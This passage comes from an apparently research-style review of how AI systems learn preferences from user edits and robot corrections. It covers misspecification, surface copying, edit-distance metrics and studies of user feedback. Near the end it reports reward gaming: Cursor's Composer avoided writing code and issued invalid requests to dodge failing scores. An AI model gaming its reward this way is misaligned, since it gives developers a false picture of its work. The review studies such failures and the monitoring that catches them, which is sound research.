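| The robot named the feature | +0.021 | 25.6 | 5 |
| The robot performed the task | −0.016 | 28.3 | 5 |
| The robot gave no guidance | −0.018 | 28.1 | 2 |

Naming the feature was the only approach that improved the result, and the gain was small. It didn't significantly reduce the workload, and people didn't clearly prefer it. After watching the robot perform the task, people often guessed wrong about which feature it had misunderstood. The researchers chose the feature, so the robot always named the right one. The study therefore tested how much a good question helps, but not whether the robot could find one.

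The benefit also came mostly from how the robot used the new demonstrations. Without the extra weight on the named feature, the change was −0.017, no better than in the other conditions. When Merker and colleagues applied the same weighting in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. A question is useful partly because it establishes what the answer is about. This suggests that a few words about the purpose of an email edit could help a learner a lot, even if the user makes the same edit they would have made anyway.

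The method for choosing questions needs a change before it can work on edits. Suppose a user's last six edited emails all had between 9 and 14 words, but their formality ranged from 0.2 to 0.9. Under the robot's method, the assistant would infer that the user controls length, and would ask about tone. But an edit, unlike a demonstration, starts from a draft, so the length may be constant only because the drafts were all about 12 words long. The assistant would first have to check that the edited emails vary less in length than the drafts did.

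Questions also interrupt people who are trying to finish an email. Suppose answering one takes 10 seconds, and fixing a draft in the wrong tone takes 30. If the assistant has a 50% chance of getting the tone wrong, asking saves an average of 15 seconds on the next email, so the question is worth asking. If the chance is only 10%, asking saves an average of 3 seconds per email, and it takes four emails to make up the time spent answering. This leaves out the disruption to the person's train of thought, which may matter more than the 10 seconds. The programmers in Nam and colleagues' study hardly ever clicked a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, even though clicking takes only a second.

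The assistant should probably save its question until the answer matters. Just after the email to Ana, the user wants to move on. When they ask for the email to Professor Okafor, the assistant could offer a formal and an informal draft, and the user would need to read only a line or two to choose. DoubleAgents already times its questions to the organiser in a similar way.

### Sorting edits by purpose

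Researchers who study revision have tried for decades to label the purpose of edits. Lan and colleagues compare 24 sets of categories, the oldest from 1981. Many first separate out the edits that change the meaning, then divide the rest further. Du and colleagues use five main categories, plus one for edits that fit none of them. People labelled 4,018 edits, and the researchers trained a small language model on most of these to label the rest of their collection. The last column gives the model's F1 score on edits not used in its training. F1 combines how often the model's labels are right with the share of true cases it finds, and a perfect score is 1.

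| Purpose | What the edit does | Share of edits | Model's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | Makes the text more formal, concise or readable | 40% | 0.69 |
| Fluency | Fixes grammar | 23% | 0.80 |
| Meaning | Updates or adds information | 22% | 0.53 |
| Coherence | Links the text together better | 10% | 0.32 |
| Style | Conveys the writer's preferences, such as tone or voice | 3% | 0.13 |

A writing assistant most needs to recognise style edits, but the model found only 7% of them. Du and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of examples, since the whole labelled set contained only 128 style edits. The model was also wrong more than half the time when it labelled an edit as a change of meaning. An assistant that used those labels to ignore changes of content, such as the change from Tuesday to Thursday, would also have discarded many useful edits.

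People found the task difficult too. Du and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. It was 0.36 among crowd workers who had passed a test, and 0.50 after linguists relabelled the edits on which the workers had no majority. Of the 1,601 edits finally labelled clarity, 1,023 had at least one different label among their three. That other label was coherence about 30% of the time and style another 30%. Some disagreement is to be expected because the categories overlap. Cutting "I hope this finds you well" makes an email more concise, which counts as clarity, but it may also express a dislike of pleasantries, which counts as style.

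The purpose of an edit may be clearer to the person who made it. For *Towards Automated Document Revision* (2022), editors independently revised the same 64 academic papers and noted their reasons where appropriate. They edited the same passage only about 30% of the time, but when they did, their labels matched about 80% of the time. The 80% figure is a simple rate of agreement, so it can't be compared directly with kappa. The 30% figure is another reason not to read much into a sentence that a user left alone, since another careful editor might well have changed it.

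Newer models do much better at labelling, at least on factual text. In *WikiSTAR* (2026), GPT-5.4 sorted edits to scientific Wikipedia articles into ten scientific categories and one for everything else. Its average F1 rose from 0.69 to 0.82 when the prompt told it to decide first whether an edit was scientific and warned it about common mistakes. It did worst on labels that need interpretation. It scored 0.61 on edits that change the scientific narrative, a label it overused, often for edits that only clarified a point. A model that sorts email edits might similarly mistake a change meant only to save space for a preference about tone.

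Most of this research assigns each edit a single purpose. Lan and colleagues call for models that can assign several, because real revisions often have more than one. *Intention-Adaptive LLM Fine-Tuning for Text Revision Generation* (2026) instead trains models to revise a text for a given purpose. When there were several purposes, the models tended to change as little as possible, and sometimes made changes that didn't reflect what the writer wanted. Different edits could also serve the same purpose. To make "less than optimal" clearer, the human writer replaced it with "inefficient", which named the actual problem, while the model replaced it with "suboptimal".

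None of the datasets in Lan and colleagues' survey contains emails or edits to AI-written drafts. Some include Wikipedia editors' explanations of their changes, but people rarely annotate their own emails. The categories also describe what kind of change the user made, but not when they would make it again. The label "style" fits "Hi Ana" whether the user greets everyone that way or only their friends.

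## What if the learner has no concept for the user's reason?

The user moved the meeting with Ana from Tuesday to Thursday because they had no time on Tuesday. An assistant that measures only length and formality can't represent that reason. A change of day alone does no harm, since it leaves the weights as they were. But a change of plan often brings other changes with it. Suppose the assistant now drafts "Hi Ana, can we meet Tuesday at 3 about the budget?" and the user sends this instead:

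> Hi Ana, can we meet Thursday at 3 about the budget? I'm away until Wednesday.

The email has grown from 11 words to 15. The assistant concludes that the user likes longer emails, because it has no better explanation.

This problem is called *misspecification*, which means that no objective the learner can represent explains what the person did. Tracking uncertainty doesn't solve it. The probabilities that the learner assigns to different combinations of weights must add up to one, so evidence against some combinations raises the probability of others, even if all of them are wrong.

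### A robot that can doubt its own features

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, gave a robot arm a way to notice this. They kept the noisily rational observation model but added a second unknown. Written with rewards, as before, the probability that a person demonstrates the path ξ is

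P(ξ | θ, β) = exp(β θ·Φ(ξ)) / Σ exp(β θ·Φ(ξ′))

where the sum runs over the possible paths. In Jeon and colleagues' formula, β described how reliably a person picks good options. Here the robot estimates β together with the weights θ. If some θ fits with a high β, the robot has an objective under which the person's behaviour makes sense. If every θ fits best with a β near zero, the behaviour looks random whatever the robot assumes the person wants, and the robot is probably missing a feature. At β = 0, all objectives make the path equally likely, so the robot's belief about θ doesn't change.

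Doubling all the weights and halving β would give the same probabilities, so the researchers fixed the length of θ at 1 to make β interpretable on its own.

They first tried this on complete demonstrations, which allow time for the full calculation. Twelve people guided the arm as it carried a cup from a shelf to a table. The robot had three features: the efficiency of the motion, the distance to the table and the distance to a laptop. When people tried to keep the cup away from the laptop, the robot identified the right feature with high confidence from 10 of the 12 demonstrations. When they tried to keep it away from their own bodies, which the robot had no feature for, β was low for every combination of weights.

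### Judging a push by its wasted effort

The full calculation is too slow for a push, so Bobu and colleagues assumed that a person first decides which features the new path should have, then pushes the arm to get them. The robot can then estimate β from the effort that didn't contribute to those features:

β̂ = k / [2λ(‖u_h‖² − ‖u*‖²)]

Here u_h is the actual push, u* is the weakest push that would have changed the features by the same amount, k is the number of dimensions of the push, and λ is the penalty on effort.

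Suppose the robot's only feature is height, and only downward force changes it. If one person pushes with 9.8 newtons down and 2 sideways, the difference in brackets is 4. If another pushes with 2 newtons down and 9.8 sideways, the difference is 96, which makes β̂ 24 times smaller. The second person was probably trying to change something other than height.

The robot turns β̂ into a probability p that its features explain the correction, also taking into account how far the features moved. To calibrate this step, the researchers recorded corrections from 12 other people whose aims they knew, and computed β̂ with and without the relevant feature on the robot's list. The update rule becomes

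θ̂ ← θ̂ + αp[Φ(ξ_h) − Φ(ξ_r)]

With p = 1, this is the all-at-once rule. With p = 0, the robot ignores the push.

In another study, 12 people corrected a robot that carried a cup too high or at the wrong angle. In half of the tasks, the robot lacked the feature they were asked to correct. In those tasks, the cautious rule left the robot's path closer to the desired one than the all-at-once rule did (p = 0.001), and the robot's weights changed less along the way (p = 0.0025). When the robot had the right feature, the two rules did not differ significantly on either measure.

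Participants noticed less unintended learning with the cautious rule (p = 0.0046), but did not feel that the robot understood them better or did the task better. Their view seems fair, since the rule only stopped the robot from learning the wrong things from their pushes and did not teach it what they wanted.

### When a wrong explanation fits

Bobu and colleagues say their biggest limitation is that a robot can explain a correction fairly well with the wrong features and mistake the remaining mismatch for slight noise. They saw a similar failure when people started from a different position and kept the cup away from their bodies. Some of their paths also happened to stay clear of the laptop, so the robot confidently inferred that the laptop was what mattered. It was less confident when it considered all 12 demonstrations together, because other people had passed close to the laptop.

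The robot's wasted-effort test would fail in the same way on the longer email to Ana. The user made five word changes, four of which were additions. Lengthening an email by four words takes at least four additions, so the edit looks like an efficient way to do that. A system that applied the test directly to text edits would therefore wrongly conclude that the user wanted a longer email.

The robot also can't tell whether a poor fit comes from a missing feature or from a wrong model of how people behave. When asked to keep the cup close to the table, most people lowered it gradually. The ideal path under the robot's feature drops at once and stays low, so the demonstrations looked poor even though the robot had the right feature. It needed all 12 demonstrations to identify the objective clearly. Likewise, a user who wants short emails but is too rushed to cut every pleasantry could look like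 someone whose reason the assistant has no concept for. An assistant that discarded every edit it couldn't explain well would learn little from such a user.

### Teaching the missing feature

A robot that detects a poor fit can skip the update or stop. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020) adds the option of asking the person to teach the missing feature. To teach distance from a laptop, the person places the robot's arm directly above the laptop, where the feature is strong, and then moves the arm away until the feature is absent, a movement called a *feature trace*.

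The person doesn't have to give any numbers. The robot trains a small neural network on pairs of points from the traces, using the Bradley-Terry model to make the feature's value fall along each trace. It treats the feature as equally strong at every starting point and equally weak at every end point. Ten traces of 39 points each yield 7,500 comparisons, which is why a few movements are enough. The robot then adds the feature to its list with a weight of zero and goes back to the original correction to update the weights.

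In tests with one feature missing, this method recovered the true objective better than a network trained on full demonstrations, even when the traces came from 12 people using a simulator and the demonstrations came from an expert using the real arm. But when the robot had to learn every feature from scratch in the later *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), the features these people had taught no longer gave a reliable advantage. The participants had also been told which features to teach. People who want a robot's movements to feel comfortable may not know how to demonstrate comfort, and the paper leaves open how a robot should decide whether to reject a badly taught feature.

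Ngui and colleagues' method of rearranging the scene builds on these traces. For text, a user could take an email that sounds too eager and tone it down in several steps, so that the assistant learns to measure eagerness. This would be much more work than typing "too eager".

No trace could teach the assistant whether the user is free on Tuesday, though. The robot learns a new feature from things it can already sense, such as the positions of its joints and of nearby objects. An assistant could learn to measure eagerness because it shows in the words of an email. But the user's free time is recorded in a calendar, and if the assistant can't read it, no number of example emails will show when the user is free next week.

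### Testing an explanation on other edits

An assistant could guard against such mistakes by checking whether a preference inferred from one edit helps predict others. Suppose it infers from the longer email to Ana that the user likes longer text, with a weight of +0.1 per word. It then compares the Bradley-Terry probabilities for three other edits by the same user with a baseline that assumes no preference.

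| Other edit | If the user likes longer emails | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Cut from 24 words to 11 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| Cut by 3 words | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| Lengthened by 2 words | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| All three together | 0.05 | 0.125 |

The supposed preference predicts these edits worse than guessing, so the assistant should hold back the update. A weight of −0.1 would score 0.20, better than the baseline of 0.25, but the test isn't fair if the assistant inferred that weight from the first edit in the table. On the other two edits, the weight scores 0.259, practically the same as the baseline. Three or four edits are too few to support a firm conclusion.

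An assistant that stores descriptions could do the same by comparing the probability a language model assigns to the user's edited texts with and without the description in the prompt.

A better baseline than chance is how people in general edit similar drafts. Deleting is easier than typing, so "prefers short emails" would predict the edits of many users better than chance even if they had no such preference. The assistant should also keep a preference it can't yet test, because the first sign of a real preference has no other edits to support it. Waiting for those edits makes learning slow for rare kinds of text. If someone writes two letters of condolence a year, it would be a long time before the assistant could rely on what it learned from the first.

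Nobody seems to have tested this check on users' edits, but three studies come close. The filter that Jeong and colleagues used on hospital summaries first separates *atomic edits*, the smallest changes that share a single intention. It then checks whether the patient's records support each one, rather than whether a preference predicts it. It would catch "I'm away until Wednesday", since nothing in the request mentions a trip. It can also remove "personal" edits, which reflect one clinician's habits. Removing them is reasonable for a model that serves a whole hospital, but they are the edits a personal assistant most needs.

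The closest existing check is the step in which PROSE drops preferences that a user's earlier texts don't support. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues explain that this step helped so little because most of the preferences it removed were harmless, either matching what the model would do anyway or applying only to one passage. Their simulated users also wrote from fixed preferences and had no private reasons, such as needing to reschedule a meeting, so the experiment couldn't show how much the check helps when people have such reasons.

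*Edit Recommendation* (Kikuta, 2026) studied models that guess what change a user will request next, and trained a second model to hold back guesses that were probably wrong. With the best guessing model, this raised the share of lists shown that contained a correct guess from 47% to 62%, but it also hid 72% of all lists, including most of the correct ones. The second model decides what to show the user, not what to learn, but the result suggests that a similar check on learning would block many good updates along with the bad ones.

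### Can't a language model just name the reason?

This problem may seem less pressing now that a learner isn't limited to explaining edits by length or formality. A language model will infer from the new email to Ana that the user is away. Even without the user's calendar, it can distinguish the change of day from a preference for long emails. The DoubleAgents prompt that separates style from content relies on this ability.

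Robots have benefited from it too. In *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024), a language model compares a person's demonstration with the robot's attempt, names a feature that explains the difference, and writes code to measure it. When the robot had to avoid a laptop and reach a new destination, it scored 0.90 on a scale from the worst path to the best. It scored 0.53 when the language model proposed features without seeing the two paths, partly because many of those features were irrelevant.

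In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), the person can state the reason in words. After hearing "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", the robot adds a feature for the laptop, broadens it to cover all electronics, and drops an irrelevant feature for a bowl. Before the robot adds a feature, a language model checks whether the existing ones already cover the complaint.

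So misspecification matters less than it did for a robot with three features, but a language model can produce an explanation for any edit, and that explanation may be wrong. Peng and colleagues prompted the model to give one specific feature that wasn't on the list yet, and to pick the most likely if several fit. They asked for a confidence score, but didn't let the model answer that nothing fit. To check the answers, they compared paths using the true features, which a robot in someone's home wouldn't have. They also say that the method only works when the language model's expectations agree with what the person wants. As Bobu and colleagues warned, the more explanations a learner can express, the more easily a wrong one will fit a single piece of evidence.

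The hardest cases are style edits made for a reason that doesn't appear in the text. Suppose the user deletes a joke from an email because Ana has just had bad news. An assistant that compares the draft with the edited version could sensibly, but wrongly, infer that the user prefers a serious tone. Separating style from content doesn't help, because the edit is a change of style. The user's next few emails might correct the mistake, or the user could explain the edit in a sentence if the assistant asked.

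Kikuta's results give an idea of how much trouble models still have guessing private facts. The requests came from real conversations with ChatGPT, and each model had five guesses. A fixed list of popular requests serves as a baseline.

| | GPT-6.1 Sol | Popular requests |
|---|---|---|
| Request adds no new information | 57% | 20% |
| Request adds new information | 18% | 9% |

The overall rate of 47% implies that roughly a quarter of the requests added something new. In one, the user wanted an email about a training session to mention that it could be held during the team's regular Monday meeting, which nothing earlier in the conversation had revealed. Guessing a change in advance is harder than explaining it afterwards, so these figures understate how well a model could interpret a finished edit. But a model also has to write the next draft before seeing how the user would change it. It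 could correctly explain why the user moved this week's meeting to Thursday and still be unable to predict which day will suit them next week.

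## When does a learner copy surface changes instead of the objective?

A learner can also copy an edit without inferring why the user made it. For example, a user moves Ana's meeting from Tuesday to Thursday, so the assistant writes "Thursday" in the next invitation. The copied word is right if that invitation is for the same week, but it may be wrong a week later, and the assistant can't tell whether it is.

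In surface copying, a learner reproduces a user's changes but misses the reason for them. The learner does well on drafts like the ones it learned from and badly on others. This failure is easy to overlook because testing on similar drafts won't reveal it.

### Bending the path or learning from the bend

Losey and O'Malley's robot, described earlier, bent its path in the direction of a push and adopted the bent path as its new plan. Losey and colleagues compared this approach in simulation with a robot that uses the bent path only as evidence about its weights. Both robots bent their paths with the same formula. Each was simulated as a point carrying a cup of coffee across a plane, and its initial path was a straight line over a laptop. The simulated person wanted the robot to go around the laptop and guided it back whenever it strayed too far from their preferred path.

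The learning robot followed the preferred path by itself after four corrections. The path-bending robot needed more corrections and more effort. (One sentence in the paper says the opposite about effort, but its conclusion and the caption to the results agree that bending took more.)

The difference comes from how much of the path each correction changes. Bending moves the path mainly near the point of contact, so the person has to push again on the next stretch. A learned weight applies to every point on the path, so once the robot has learned to stay away from the laptop, it replans the whole route, including parts the person never touched.

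The simulation favoured learning the objective over copying, because the person's wishes depended on a feature the robot already had. If the person had been steering around a vase that the robot had no feature for, the robot would have learned a wrong weight or none, while the bent path would still have gone where they pushed. Copying is also adequate when a situation repeats exactly. An assistant that stored the message to Ana and reused it for a weekly budget meeting might never need correcting.

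For text, the closest comparison is the one discussed earlier, between showing a model a user's past texts and describing the user's preferences to it. Descriptions did better in Gao and colleagues' results, but examples did better in Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues' results.

### What a low edit count can hide

A learner that tries to minimise edit distance is especially likely to copy surface changes instead of the objective, because edit distance depends only on which words changed and not on why. In the email to Dr Lee, deleting a harmless pleasantry counted as six changes and correcting the day counted as only one.

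The same problem is more serious in clinical notes. According to *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, clinicians often correct names, doses and details of tests, where a small change can alter the medical meaning. They also turn long paragraphs into lists and move passages to other sections. Moving a 40-word passage can count as 80 changes (40 deletions and 40 insertions), while correcting a dose may count as one. If a model is trained to minimise this count, putting the passage in the right section can then reduce it 80 times as much as getting the dose right.

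The count also depends heavily on who is editing. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* reports that physicians changed a median of 9.0% of the words in 960 AI-drafted notes, but the averages for individual physicians ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. The median was 8.3% in family practice and 34.4% in otolaryngology (ear, nose and throat). A new model could therefore look worse than the old one just because it drafted more notes for otolaryngologists.

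A model can reduce the number of edits without writing better drafts by producing text that users don't bother to change. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a trial of AI-drafted replies to patients in which some physicians found the tone overly nice. Yet in the examples given, physicians kept the pleasantries and edited the substance.

Users also miss errors. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, six physicians each worked from a draft that described a splint and a dressing the patient had never received. Five removed the invented treatment, and the least experienced left it in. A learner using edit distance would have taken that physician's note as evidence that the passage was fine.

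Suppose the user wants to invite Ana to a meeting and send her the agenda. The table shows four possible drafts.

| Draft | Words | Words changed | Changes per word | What Ana receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete but too formal | 60 | 12 | 0.20 | A good email |
| The same, plus 40 words of pleasantries | 100 | 12 | 0.12 | A long-winded email |
| Very short, without the agenda | 15 | 6 | 0.40 | An email without the agenda |
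| Right tone, but a wrong day that the user overlooks | 60 | 0 | 0 | An invitation for the wrong day |

Only the complete draft leads to a good email, but neither measure ranks it above third. The plain count ranks the draft with the wrong day first and the short one second. Dividing the count by the draft's length, as Misra and colleagues do, removes the short draft's advantage but gives padded drafts better scores.

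Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues tested how well edit distance tracks what a model knows about the user. They gave a model every subset of a simulated user's preferences and had it write texts with each. On their PLUME benchmark, edit distance correlated only weakly with the quality of the known preferences (−0.11), whereas a good measure would fall steadily as the model learned more about the user. When a language model instead scored how clearly the text showed each preference, the correlation was 0.73.

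This comparison is somewhat biased against edit distance, because users in PLUME write their own text from scratch, and two good texts can share few words. On the older PRELUDE benchmark, where the simulated user edits the draft, the correlations were −0.39 for edit distance and 0.42 for the language model's scores. Edit distance therefore did about as well as the language model there, though neither correlation was strong. Gröner and Chiou likewise found that people's ratings of drafts were only weakly related to how much they edited them.

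In the clearest case of reward gaming in a real product, Cursor's Composer asked questions to avoid writing risky code. Jackson and colleagues noticed through monitoring that the share of responses in which it edited code was falling, and they changed the reward. They report that the share would otherwise have fallen steeply.

Composer also found a way to avoid bad scores. It has to issue a request in the right format to read a file or run a command, and Cursor at first discarded training examples in which the request was invalid. Composer learned to issue invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid requests as failures.

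Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are less likely to work on real users, because people who are trying to get something done won't tolerate them. That is plausible when a coding assistant stops writing code, but few users would complain about an unnecessary pleasantry, and they can't complain about mistakes they haven't noticed.

### Does feedback improve the substance or only the polish?

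Researchers disagree about whether people's natural reactions can teach a model anything of substance. The two main studies examine messages that users send during a chat, such as "Could you label the y-axis?", not direct edits. They are relevant because anyone who trains a model on edits also has to decide how to judge the result.

Liu and colleagues collected complaints and requests for changes from two public sets of chat logs, LMSYS and WildChat. They then had GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model than most of those in the logs, answer each original question twice, once from the question alone and once from the question, the old answer and the user's feedback. They trained two small models, Vicuna 7B and Mistral 7B, on 20,000 answers of each kind. GPT-4 scored the trained models on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short, human-written test questions, and on 500 longer, more complex questions from WildBench.

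| Logs and trained model | MT-Bench, question only | MT-Bench, with feedback | WildBench, question only | WildBench, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS, Vicuna | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
| LMSYS, Mistral | 5.87 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
| WildChat, Vicuna | 6.38 | 6.86 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| WildChat, Mistral | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

Feedback improved three of the four scores on MT-Bench and lowered all four on WildBench. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench questions spell out what the user wants, and that training on feedback may teach a model to guess at unstated wishes instead of following instructions. If so, this would be surface copying, because the model would be adding what earlier users had requested to answers where nobody wanted it.

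They also used a reward model to compare the new answers directly. On the LMSYS data, it scored the answer written with feedback higher only 19% of the time when given just the original question, and 48% of the time when also given the feedback. So even when its input included the user's complaint, the reward model did not favour the answers meant to fix it.

A year later, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argued in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that the judges were at fault. They took 500 answers to difficult questions, mostly about mathematics and code, and had a language model write four faulty versions of each, one for each type of error, such as swapping cause and effect or leaving out a crucial step. The model also wrote a short user message explaining how to fix each of the 2,000 errors. Two models, Gemini 3 Flash and the much smaller Qwen3 8B,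 then revised the faulty answers with and without the message. Don-Yehiya and colleagues repeated the test with 1,000 pieces of feedback from real conversations.

A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, checked whether each revision had fixed the problem. In a separate test, it received both revisions, but not the feedback, and chose the better one. The last column covers only cases where the revision made with feedback fixed the problem and the other did not, so an ideal judge would score 100%.

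| Data and revising model | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback | Judge chose the fixed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors, Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3% | 95.6% | 54.6% |
| Planted errors, Qwen3 8B | 49.2% | 80.8% | 80.8% |
| Real feedback, Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% | 34% |
| Real feedback, Qwen3 8B | 26% | 53% | 54% |

(For Qwen3 8B and planted errors, the paper's text gives 42.7% and 77.9% instead of the 49.2% and 80.8% in its tables. The gain is large either way.)

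The judge could recognise the planted errors. When it compared a faulty answer with the original, which differed in little else, it chose the original at least 96.6% of the time. It did worse when the two answers also differed in other ways. In another analysis, more revisions improved facts, completeness or logic with feedback than without it, and relatively fewer improved tone, brevity or layout. Don-Yehiya and colleagues conclude that the judge gives too much credit for style.

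They also found that models are worse at judging revisions of errors they can't fix unaided. When Gemini 3 Flash judged Qwen's revisions, it chose correctly 87.7% of the time on errors it could fix unaided, but 72.2% of the time on errors it could fix only with feedback. This matters for user edits because the most valuable ones correct something the model couldn't have corrected by itself.

The results on planted errors are convincing because the right answer is known and human checks agreed closely with the automatic ones (kappa 0.81). The results on real feedback are much less convincing. Human agreement with the automatic check was only 0.24, so we can't be sure that the judge was wrong whenever it chose the supposedly unfixed answer.

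The reply doesn't fully explain the earlier results either. GPT-4 scored the answers on both of Liu and colleagues' benchmarks, so a preference for style would have to distort its scores much more on WildBench than on MT-Bench. That is possible, since WildBench is harder. But Don-Yehiya and colleagues revised answers without training any models, so they haven't shown that better judges would turn the losses into gains.

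A difference in design may also matter. In Liu and colleagues' study, the model that received feedback also saw the old answer, and the model without feedback did not. Seeing the old answer may have led the model to repeat its faults. Don-Yehiya and colleagues showed the faulty answer both with and without feedback, so their comparison is a cleaner test of the feedback.

Finally, Don-Yehiya and colleagues removed real feedback that reflected only one user's taste, such as a request to make a pasta recipe vegan. Just under half of the feedback passed this filter. Their results therefore support using feedback to correct mistakes, but don't show whether a model can learn an individual's preferences from it.

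### Tests that separate the words from the reason

If a developer holds back a random tenth of a user's edits for testing, the same recipients, phrases and kinds of email will appear in both the training and test data, so a learner that copies surface changes can do well on the test. Holding back whole groups of edits, such as all those by certain users or all those to letters of complaint, reveals more. A personal assistant has only one user, so its developer can hold back kinds of text.

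A more direct test uses requests where copying the earlier change and acting on the reason lead to different drafts. Robots need such tests too, as when Ngui and colleagues found that models trained on corrections to the arm avoided the place where a laptop and a cup had stood, rather than the laptop itself. For email, the tests might look like this:

| What the user did, and why | Test | If the learner copied the change | If it learned the reason |
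|---|---|---|---|
| Moved meetings from Tuesday to Thursday, because they teach on Tuesdays | The calendar now shows teaching on Thursdays and a free Tuesday | Proposes Thursday | Proposes Tuesday |
| Deleted "I hope this finds you well", because they dislike stock phrases | A request for a different kind of letter | Opens with "I trust you are keeping well" | Opens with the point of the letter |
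| Cut emails to Ana, because she reads them on her phone | An email to Ana, who now wants full details for a report | Sends two lines | Includes the details |

The tester has to know the reason for an edit in advance. That is easy with a simulated user, but real users would have to explain some of their edits, and their explanations might be incomplete.

Content and style also need separate scores. Jeong and colleagues scored them separately for the hospital summaries. After training on raw simulated edits, Qwen 2.5 7B used more of the medical terms in the clinicians' summaries, and its score for this rose from 0.253 to 0.380, but its accuracy score fell sharply, as described earlier. The training would have looked successful if they had measured only the use of medical terms.

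The researchers had removed unsupported details from the reference summaries, so reproducing those details did not raise a model's score. The score still rose because it measured what the new summaries had in common with the references and was little affected by what else they contained. As Jeong and colleagues removed more of the unsupported edits from the training data, accuracy improved steadily while the gains in matching the clinicians' content hardly changed, so those edits had contributed almost nothing useful.

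This experiment meets the requirement for separate scores, but not the other requirements. No patient's records appeared in both the training and test data, but all the texts were hospital summaries, and no test checked what happens when copying an edit's wording would conflict with following the reason for it.

Misra and colleagues tested their models with a second simulated user, but that user had the same preferences and edited the same kinds of text. They measured success only by edit distance. The models sometimes learned a format without learning where to use it. Besides the summary mentioned earlier that wrongly used questions and answers, another was written in ordinary prose when the user wanted questions and answers.

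Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues scored each preference separately, which can show that a model has learned to use emojis but not a particular tone. They didn't score whether the summaries were accurate. Chakrabarty and colleagues came closest to a test that separates surface cues from quality, and their reward model did no better than chance when comparing two chatbot answers. But the internet users who judged those pairs may have wanted different things than professional writers do.

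No experiment on edits seems to have passed all these tests. An experimenter could run them fairly easily with simulated users, whose reasons for editing are known. Repeating them with people who edit their own emails would be harder.

### What could keep a learner from copying?

Developers commonly penalise a new model for straying from the original one. DPO and the reinforcement learning that Misra and colleagues analyse both include such a penalty, whose strength is β. It limits the damage from wrong lessons, but weakens right ones just as much. Suppose a draft full of pleasantries needs two fewer changes than a plain one. In Misra and colleagues' formula for the ideal assistant, the ratio of the first draft's probability to the plain draft's is 7.4 times what it was under the original model if β is 1, and 1.6 times if β is 4. A real improvement that saves the user two changes gets the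 same boost. In Misra and colleagues' experiments, the DPO models also repeated themselves despite the penalty.

The robot's version of this safeguard is its prior belief about the weights. The prior only sets the size of each step, so it offers little protection against mistakes that people make consistently.

A developer can also collect many edits before changing anything. Jackson and colleagues report that Cursor needs large batches because the signal from users is noisy, and that collecting data from the current model reduces the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps. They don't compare large batches with smaller ones. For a single user, *PREDICT*, the forerunner of PROSE, checks a preference against at least two of the user's texts before dropping it, so that one mistaken judgment by the language model can't remove a correct preference.

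Combining evidence in this way has a small measured benefit, as PROSE's checking step showed. When Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues adapted CIPHER to their benchmark, the version that drew on five past texts did no better than the version that drew on one (0.09 versus 0.14 on a scale from −2 to 2). A larger collection also cannot remove habits that many users share, such as leaving pleasantries unedited.

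Combining edits from many users can also hide differences between them. Jeong and colleagues tried to remove edits that reflected one clinician's taste, but their automatic labels agreed with experts on only 13 of 25 edits. The experts were unanimous on 16. For two of the three models, also removing the edits labeled as personal taste gave the most accurate summaries but reduced the gains in matching what clinicians wrote. Some of those edits were apparently useful to everyone.

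Cursor's monitoring is the safeguard with the best evidence, since it caught a real failure. The company also tests each new version of Composer before release. But monitoring works only if someone measures the right thing. A falling rate of code changes is easy to see on a chart. If an email assistant slowly filled its drafts with polite phrases, however, the edit distance would fall, which would look like success.

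If users could see what the assistant has inferred, they might catch mistakes that no chart reveals. Like Gao and colleagues, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues count this as an advantage of written descriptions but didn't test it. A simple experiment would be to give the assistant a wrong preference, such as "prefers short emails" for someone who is brief only with Ana, and see how many users correct it. Half of them could see the description and the other half the email the assistant would write to Professor Okafor, where the mistake should be easier to spot.
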